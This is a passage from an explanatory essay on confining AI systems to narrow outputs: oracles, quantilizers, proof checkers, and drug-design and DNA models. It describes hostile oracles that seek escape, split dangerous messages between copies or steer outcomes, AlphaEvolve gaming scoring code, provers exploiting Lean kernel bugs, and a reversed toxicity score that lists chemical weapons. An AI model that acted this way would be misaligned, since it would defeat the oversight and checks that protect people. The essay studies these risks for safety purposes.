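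The quantilizer's guarantee also limits how much damage a short answer can do, if the base distribution is a random pick from the list. A hostile machine that picks one of two policies is at most twice as harmful as a coin toss between them, and one that returns *b* bits is at most 2ᵇ times as harmful as a random pick.

That guarantee offers little reassurance when the choice is between policies. If only one of two policies leads to catastrophe, a coin toss picks it half the time and a hostile machine picks it every time. People who would have chosen correctly 80% of the time alone would go from a 20% risk of catastrophe to a certain one by taking the machine's advice. As with any quantilizer, repeated use weakens the guarantee, and after ten yes-or-no questions the factor of two becomes 1,024.

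### Armstrong's list of permitted answers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) work out a similar design in more detail. They assume that an oracle has unlimited intelligence, that it gets the highest possible reward if it escapes, and that at least one output would let it escape. If it can return anything, it will return such an output. Their "low-bandwidth" oracle can choose only from a list of answers that people have judged safe.

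In the most extreme version the list contains only "yes" and "no", which is one bit. In another example, the designers are confident that no 5-bit message is dangerous, so the oracle can choose among 32. Each use of the oracle is an episode with four steps:

1. People write the list and decide how they will score the answer.
2. The oracle picks an item.
3. People act on the answer and observe what happens.
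4. They give the oracle its reward, and the episode ends.

For example, people might ask the oracle which of *m* companies' shares will do best over the next week. If the company it chooses comes *r*th, its reward is (*m* − *r*)/(*m* − 1). With five companies, the oracle earns 1 for naming the best, 0.75 for the second best and nothing for the worst.

The design works only if the oracle cares only about the current episode. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke build this condition into their model, but developers would have to produce it through training. A commenter on Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) explained why that is difficult. He wanted evidence that training will find a system with this property, not just an argument that a reward-seeking system would do best by having it.

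Two oracles can also get around the limit by each giving part of an answer. Suppose a question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits, and the designers ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. If people can check the first half before they run the second oracle, there is no problem. If they can't, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. The designers vetted the 32 short messages each oracle could send, but not the 1,024 combinations.

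Some questions are bad for this oracle because the answer changes the outcome. In a small experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke, a neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. For that company, a prediction of 10.5 would have been exactly right. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on such a question has a reason to choose the future that is easiest to predict.

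The experiment tested their other design, the "counterfactual" oracle, which may return an answer of any length. Occasionally, a machine hides the answer from everyone and scores it automatically once the facts are known. In all other cases, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. It gains nothing by influencing its readers, so the protection comes from its incentives and doesn't restrict its options. The network learnt to predict the profits of companies whose forecasts stayed hidden, but its forecasts for the other companies remained wrong because it was predicting what would happen if nobody saw them.

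Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to put to either oracle. He acknowledged that the restrictions prevent people from asking whatever they like or discussing a question with the oracle. But he thought the low-bandwidth oracle could do surprisingly useful work, such as choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund. People would fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, and reward the oracle if its choice looked better after a year.

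Choosing one project from a list of a million conveys about 20 bits, and nobody could closely examine that many projects before listing them. A commenter noticed another problem, much like Bob's. If a hostile AI is about to appear and one of the listed options would stop it, the oracle may recommend a different option so that the hostile AI wins and gives the oracle the maximum reward. The shop's customer-service agent also picks from a fixed list, but its worst option only sends a customer to the wrong page.

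### Why a valid proof is harder to fake than a high score

The provability oracle also produces a single bit, but it can produce a 1 only by supplying a valid proof. If the proof checker works, even a hostile machine can't make people believe a false theorem.

An oracle that may return only a proof can still hold proofs back, so people learn very little when it returns none. Given 100 theorems it could prove, it could produce any of 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of success and failure, which gives it some influence over what people learn and when. However, people chose all the theorems, and every theorem it proves is true.

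A program that scores answers numerically gives much weaker protection. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to propose changes to programs and keeps the versions that score best. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried it on 67 mathematical problems, and it repeatedly found loopholes in their scoring code. In one case Tao described, they wanted a polygon where every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The scoring code counted distances as equal if they differed by no more than a tiny rounding error. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost exactly the same place, which made the differences small enough to pass.

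Other loopholes arose where the code checked a condition at only some points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the code tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function (*x* − 0.1)(*x* − 0.2) passes all eleven tests, but at *x* = 0.15 it equals −0.0025. A proof would have to cover every *x* in the range, including 0.15. Mathematicians can close such loopholes with exact arithmetic or cautious worst-case limits, but they have to think of doing so for each problem.

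Proof checkers have weaknesses too. The most widely used one for new mathematics is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, which a small program called the kernel then checks. A Lean file can also contain ordinary code that runs while the computer prepares the proof. Lean's manual warns that a determined attacker could use such code to take over the user's system, and it puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as deliberate attacks. The candidate space therefore includes harmful code as well as proofs, much as GenProg's included programs that could delete files.

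The manual's strictest procedure, which uses a tool called comparator, closely resembles the last row of Alice's table:

1. People write the theorem in a file that the prover can't touch.
2. Comparator builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer.
3. It exports the proof as plain data.
4. Outside the sandbox, the kernel checks that data, and comparator confirms that the theorem is the one people wrote.

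People still have to trust the logic, the kernel, the sandbox and comparator itself. They also have to state the theorem correctly, because a valid proof of the wrong statement will pass.

Two serious bugs in the kernel came to light in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean (2026), it allowed a malicious program to get any statement accepted, but did not affect comparator. Six days later the developers fixed a second bug, found by Ramana Kumar, that also affected comparator. A separate checker called nanoda didn't have this bug, but Kumar showed that one malicious proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda (Lean, 2026). Two independent checkers protect well against accidental errors because they seldom have the same bug, but they protect less well against a prover that looks for a separate bug in each.

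The LessWrong post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a bet on whether a flawed proof of a significant result will pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. The bettors agree that such a proof would indicate serious misalignment in the model as well as weakness in Lean.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

When Bob calls the machine useless, Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how the prime numbers are spread along the number line. Bob asks how that would save the world.

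On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct.

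The certification answered the main doubts about proof checkers. The theorem was a one-line statement already in Mathlib, so the prover could not choose a convenient wording. A team at MIT rebuilt the proof on an isolated computer and got an identical file, and comparator confirmed that it proved the right statement (Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber* describes these checks). Several programs then checked an exported copy with no runnable code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument.

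Alice's question has more or less been answered. (Lean's logic is somewhat stronger than ZF, but few mathematicians would worry about the difference here.) Suppose that her machine had done the work and returned only a 1. That bit would have been valuable, because many published theorems assume the hypothesis and would all have become certain at once. But most mathematicians already believed it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says that the conclusion surprised nobody, and that mathematicians will spend months searching the proof for ideas they can use elsewhere. In this example, the restriction removes most of what mathematicians wanted, because Alice's checker would have discarded the proof.

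Bob's standard was also much stricter than usefulness to mathematicians. He doesn't dispute Alice's claim that the machine might take mathematics further than people could in two hundred years. He objects that AI safety researchers seldom reach the point where they have a precise theorem and only need to know whether it is true. Most of their work is finding the right theorem to prove. He estimates that such a machine could have advanced some fields of mathematics by decades, but his own by only a week or a month.

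The events of 2026 fit both halves of that answer. AI has helped to solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, and OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October, so Alice was largely right about mathematics. But a theorem about prime numbers doesn't stop anybody from building a dangerous AI. Arbital's *Oracle* likewise says that we might be able to build the provability oracle safely but can't see how to use it to save the world.

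Yudkowsky treats it as an open problem to name a task that a safely limited system could do and that would greatly reduce the danger from AI. Building only provability oracles wouldn't solve this problem, because nobody can make every developer in the world do the same. Alice's last idea is to let the machine suggest theorems as well as prove them, perhaps including an outline of a safe AI. Bob replies that this gives the machine a rich set of outputs again, and that it might hide a fatal trick in the outline. A correct proof about a design doesn't show that people should build it.

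### The prover was not confined to mathematics

The Riemann proof shows that people can trust a result from a system they don't fully trust or understand, provided that a separate checker verifies it first. It doesn't show that a system confined to mathematics could produce such results, because Claude is a general-purpose model and only the final check was narrow.

Anthropic has described the work behind an earlier partial result, published in August, which raised the proven share of zeros in the right place from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. An unreleased research version of Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. They ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts and downloaded 54 research papers. An employee who isn't a mathematician set the task and then mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". A software agent with such wide permissions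 could have done many things besides mathematics.

In November a person contributed more. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a letter in which Alpöge says he steered the work towards a promising combination of ideas and Claude then left him behind. Their collaboration was the sort of long discussion that Armstrong's restrictions rule out. A system that knew only axioms might also have found a proof, but without that guidance or 150 years of other people's ideas.

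Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a hypothetical AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to settle the Riemann hypothesis. Nothing of the kind happened, which fits Ngo's guess that the argument about dangerous plans probably fails for this task. Yudkowsky still found the news alarming. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including building better AI. Understanding AI points out that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. If Yudkowsky is right, the checker that makes a proof safe to believe also provides a very good training signal for systems that won't be limited to proofs.

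### When the theorem describes an attack

Ten days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which hides information in many-dimensional grids of points. An internal Claude research model had found the results. The Record reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that the proofs are machine-checked in Lean. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems, and the fourth describes a new attack.

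The attack is a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. It beats earlier methods only on problems far larger than those in use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent researchers, called the number of operations needed to break today's systems "galactic". The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that this number has at least 302 digits.

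Still, NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the result surprised at least one independent researcher who had reviewed it before its release. The panel expects others to improve the attack soon, and says the important question is whether improvements could ever threaten the real standards. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the panel advises organisations to keep moving to the new systems and to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics. Anthropic says its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which both standards use, has fallen somewhat (The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026)). NIST said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards it sets.

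This attack has done no damage, but a more practical one would have passed the same checks. A proof checker confirms that an argument is valid but cannot detect whether the theorem is dangerous to know.

Alice's machine would have kept the attack itself secret, because the checker discards the proof and returns one bit. That protects people against the machine, but not against whoever chooses the theorems. Suppose someone wants to find the smaller prime factor of 91, which must lie between 2 and 9. They ask for a proof that 91 has a factor from 2 to 5, and also for a proof that it doesn't, so that a failure to find a proof can't be mistaken for a "no". The machine proves the second statement. It then proves that 6 or 7 is a factor and that 6 isn't, so three answers are enough to reveal the factor 7.

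The same method works on the large numbers used in RSA, an encryption system that protects much of the internet's traffic. RSA is secure only as long as nobody can factor a number in the public key. That number typically has 2,048 binary digits, so its smaller prime factor has at most 1,024, and about 1,024 one-bit answers would reveal it. Each answer would concern a theorem that looks like a harmless fact about whole numbers. The machine would have to be able to factor the number, but if it could, limiting its output to one bit at a time would hardly slow a thief down.

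Operators could refuse questions about cryptography, but that would hold back some mathematics. The boundary would also be hard to draw, since number theory seemed to have almost no practical use until cryptographers began to use it in the 1970s. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, on 5 December, the companies said they had limited who can see other findings about cryptographic weaknesses, which they had reported to the US government. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

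## Drug-design software: a narrow domain that contains dangerous options

Drug design is a narrow domain, like mathematics, and a few of the possible answers can do harm. Every candidate is a small molecule, so the software can't return a plan to bribe a regulator or to copy itself to another computer. But some small molecules are chemical weapons, and a drug company found that it could make its software list them by changing very little.

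### How the software ranks molecules

Connor Coley, a chemical engineer at MIT, described two ways to search for a drug by computer at a 2022 workshop, which Saeed, Hotchkiss and colleagues (2023) summarised in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Chemistry*. In virtual screening, a program scores every molecule in a ready-made library. In the other method, the program invents molecules as it goes along:

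1. A generator proposes new molecules.
2. Other models predict their properties, such as how strongly each one acts on a chosen protein and how toxic it is.
3. The program combines these predictions into a score and keeps the top-ranked molecules.
4. It adjusts the generator to propose more molecules like those, and the cycle repeats.

The last step changes the base distribution, so molecules that were very rare at first can become common.

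Lawfare quotes an estimate that there are more than 10⁶⁰ possible molecules. Chemists usually want a varied list of good ones rather than a single best one. Stańczak and Niazi (2026) explain in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* that any one type of molecule will usually fail for reasons unrelated to how well it binds to its target. For example, it may be too hard to make, or it may also act on the wrong proteins.

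Suppose the program has four candidates and rates the benefit and toxicity of each from 0 to 10. The table shows what happens if it subtracts toxicity from the score, as a drug company would want, or adds it instead.

| Candidate | Benefit | Toxicity | Score if toxicity counts against it | Score if toxicity counts in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Second | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
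| Third | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Fourth | 6 | 9 | −3 | 15 |

The fourth candidate moves from last place to first, although the candidates and the predictions about them stay the same. As with best-of-*n* sampling, a longer search makes a molecule like this less likely to be picked under the first score and more likely under the second.

### A search with the score reversed

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is a small company in North Carolina that looks for treatments for rare and neglected diseases. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked it to speak about how people might misuse drug-discovery AI. The team later wrote that they had never thought about such misuse before, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

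Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, changed their software to reward predicted toxicity, which it normally penalised. In less than six hours it listed about 40,000 molecules. Scientific American reports in *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons, Researchers Warn* that some were known chemical weapons and many were new. Urbina said the work was no different from the company's usual search for drugs.

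The researchers stopped there, without making any of the molecules or using the computer to narrow down the list, because they wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line. They published an account of the experiment in 2022 with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats.

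### A listed molecule still has to be made

The main reply was that having a list of molecules is far from having a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that people in past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. She thought it could be premature to regulate the software before anyone had shown that it would readily help people develop weapons.

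Urbina told Chemistry World that the list would also include some false positives. There may be many near the top, since picking the highest scores favours overestimates. But the software did find known weapons, so its predictions can't all have been worthless. Even if 99% of the list were false positives, 400 dangerous molecules would remain.

Coley said at the workshop that the concern was obvious but "should not be overblown". He pointed out that software for planning how to make a molecule worked well for typical drugs but less well for molecules like those used in chemical weapons. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, add that a new chemical weapon would still be illegal under the existing treaty, and that traditional ones would be easier to produce. The article, which Invernizzi also co-wrote, still calls the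 experiment a wake-up call.

*Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2026) treats the path to a weapon as a chain of barriers that includes design, manufacture, testing and use. If a group has a one-in-ten chance of getting past each of these four barriers, its overall chance is one in 10,000. Software that made the design step certain would raise this tenfold, to one in 1,000. Both sides of the argument can therefore be right, since the other barriers prevent most attempts and the software still adds to the risk. The software may make little difference to a state with its own chemists and laboratories.

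Urbina and his colleagues worried that too few checks existed on companies that make molecules to order, and wrote that a single "bad apple" could cause actual harm. Their recommendations included ethical training for students and a hotline for reporting anyone developing toxic molecules for non-medical purposes. They didn't claim that their list was a weapon. They also said AI had important uses in healthcare, and Ekins didn't want people to think of the software as bad.

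The manufacturing barrier may weaken. In *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026), an expert group at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons says that AI could reduce the expertise and time needed to design toxic chemicals. It also warns that automated laboratories, which are still found mostly in advanced research, could reduce the need for skills that chemists learn only by practice. The International AI Safety Report 2026 finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI adds to the real-world risk, given the practical barriers to production, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

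### The same roads with worse destinations

Alex MacKerell, who directs a drug-design centre at the University of Maryland, told Scientific American that the neural network shows chemists "which roads to take" to reach a biological effect. The network searches much as a route planner does, but the options it can find include dangerous molecules.

| | Route planner | Drug-design software |
|---|---|---|
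| What every candidate is | A drive along mapped roads | A small molecule |
| What the usual criterion favours | Short journeys | Useful effects and low toxicity |
| What the worst criterion would favour | Drives that endanger people in or near one vehicle | Poisons that could kill many people if someone made and used them |

A molecule's possible effects are not limited in the way a route's are. As with Tallinn's data packets, a candidate molecule's format reveals very little about what it can do.

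This case counts against the idea that an AI system is dangerous only if it can choose from many kinds of action. The dangerous molecules were already among the candidates for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals' software, and the usual criterion kept them at the bottom of the ranking. The company didn't add any new kind of option. Nor did the danger depend on the enormous number of possible molecules, since a short list can also include dangerous options.

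The experiment is weaker evidence about accidental harm. Ekins and Urbina reversed the score on purpose, and Karnofsky's claim that a tool would be safe did not cover malicious users. An accident is possible if a toxicity model wrongly rates a poison as harmless and lets it rise to the top of a list of drugs. But developers looking for a medicine would normally test the molecule for safety before giving it to people, whereas someone looking for a weapon would have no reason to reject it for being toxic.

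### Keeping the score in the right hands

Since the criterion caused the trouble, one remedy is to stop users from changing it. Ekins suggested that developers could keep the software on their own computers and let people send it requests. It could then generate only molecules with low predicted toxicity, and developers could limit who used it and how many molecules each person received. Someone looking for a medicine would lose little beyond some convenience and privacy, but the restrictions would be a nuisance for researchers who study poisons in order to treat or detect them.

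Removing the software's knowledge of toxicity would be a much worse remedy, because the software needs that knowledge to recognise harmful side effects. Campbell and colleagues call accurate toxicity prediction critical for avoiding accidental harm. Similarly, Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that people use the same information to create a biological weapon as they do to create an antidote or a vaccine.

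A developer can't control the score after releasing a model for anyone to download and run. Many biological models are released this way, so their developers have tried to limit what the models learn.

### A model that never saw human viruses

Evo 2 is a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, and its partners. It learnt from 9.3 trillion DNA "letters" and can predict the effects of mutations and write new sequences. Its candidates are stretches of DNA instead of small molecules, but the problem is similar because a few of the possible sequences belong to dangerous viruses.

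In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain that they trained the model without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. They wanted to release the model openly without helping anyone design viruses that cause human disease. In their tests, its predictions about proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. When they tried to make it generate such proteins, the results were effectively random.

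The model still did well on the rest of biology. In tests, it was over 90% accurate at predicting which mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, were harmless and which might cause disease, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025). Researchers have also used Evo 2 and its predecessor to design viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* says that such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

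These results show that the restricted model is useful, but not how much usefulness the restriction removed. Measuring that requires a second model that differs only in having seen the excluded data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein models of several sizes, some on all the data and others without viral proteins. They tested how closely each model's ranking of mutations matched the ranking from laboratory results, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The table shows how much the score improved from the smallest model to the largest.

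| Proteins tested | Improvement with all the data | Improvement without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other | 0.232 | 0.231 |

Filtering barely reduced the model's capability outside virology. On another task, predicting which parts of a protein touch each other, the largest filtered model did slightly better than its unfiltered counterpart on non-viral proteins. The lost capability matters almost entirely to people who work with viruses, including those who develop vaccines.

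These averages also make the filter look more precise than it was. Most of the lost performance on viral proteins came from one family of viruses, and performance on some other families hardly fell. A model can evidently learn a good deal about some viral proteins from nonviral ones. The tests also measured general skill with viral proteins, which is only an indirect guide to whether a model could help someone design a dangerous virus.

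### Does the restriction last?

Brixi and colleagues warned that later changes to their model might get around the exclusion. Two assessments have since supported that warning. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) concludes that leaving out data has clear limits as a safeguard, because determined people may still be able to recover the harmful abilities. Maiwald and colleagues found that the exclusion was moderately effective but not durable against someone with the relevant data and modest computing resources. It took longer to undo in larger models, but not long enough to change that conclusion.

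Leaving out data has a further weakness in chemistry, where many models predict a number, such as a molecule's toxicity, and can extend a pattern beyond the examples they have seen. A model that learns the rule *y* = 2*x* from values of *x* up to 5 will correctly predict 20 when *x* is 10. Campbell and colleagues found that omitting the sensitive examples did not prevent this kind of extrapolation.

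They propose keeping those examples but adding random errors to them. Adding the errors made predictions less reliable in the sensitive region. Their test on real molecules used a harmless property, how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. If developers did the same with toxicity, the model would be least reliable about the most poisonous molecules. That would hinder someone looking for a weapon, but it might also weaken the warning a drug company needs.

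Another approach is to restrict access to data. In February 2026, more than 100 researchers backed limits on a narrow band of new, sensitive pathogen data, while leaving most biological data open, according to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026). Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a co-author, said legitimate researchers should keep their access. She also said no expert-backed framework identifies which data are dangerous, so developers have to decide for themselves. Such limits work best for data that nobody has published yet.

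Restricting one specialised model may also achieve less as general-purpose AI improves, because a limit on one program's candidate space doesn't stop someone from using another program. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that general-purpose systems may increasingly be able to approximate some of what restricted biological tools do.

The remaining controls apply to physical materials. The United States has introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Such rules can stop a dangerous order whichever program produced the design, without limiting the software's useful abilities. But the supplier has to recognise the order as dangerous, which is harder if the design is unlike anything known. According to Hindustan Times, RAND, an American research organisation, says no single safeguard is enough and recommends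 combining limits on access with screening of materials and efforts to detect misuse.
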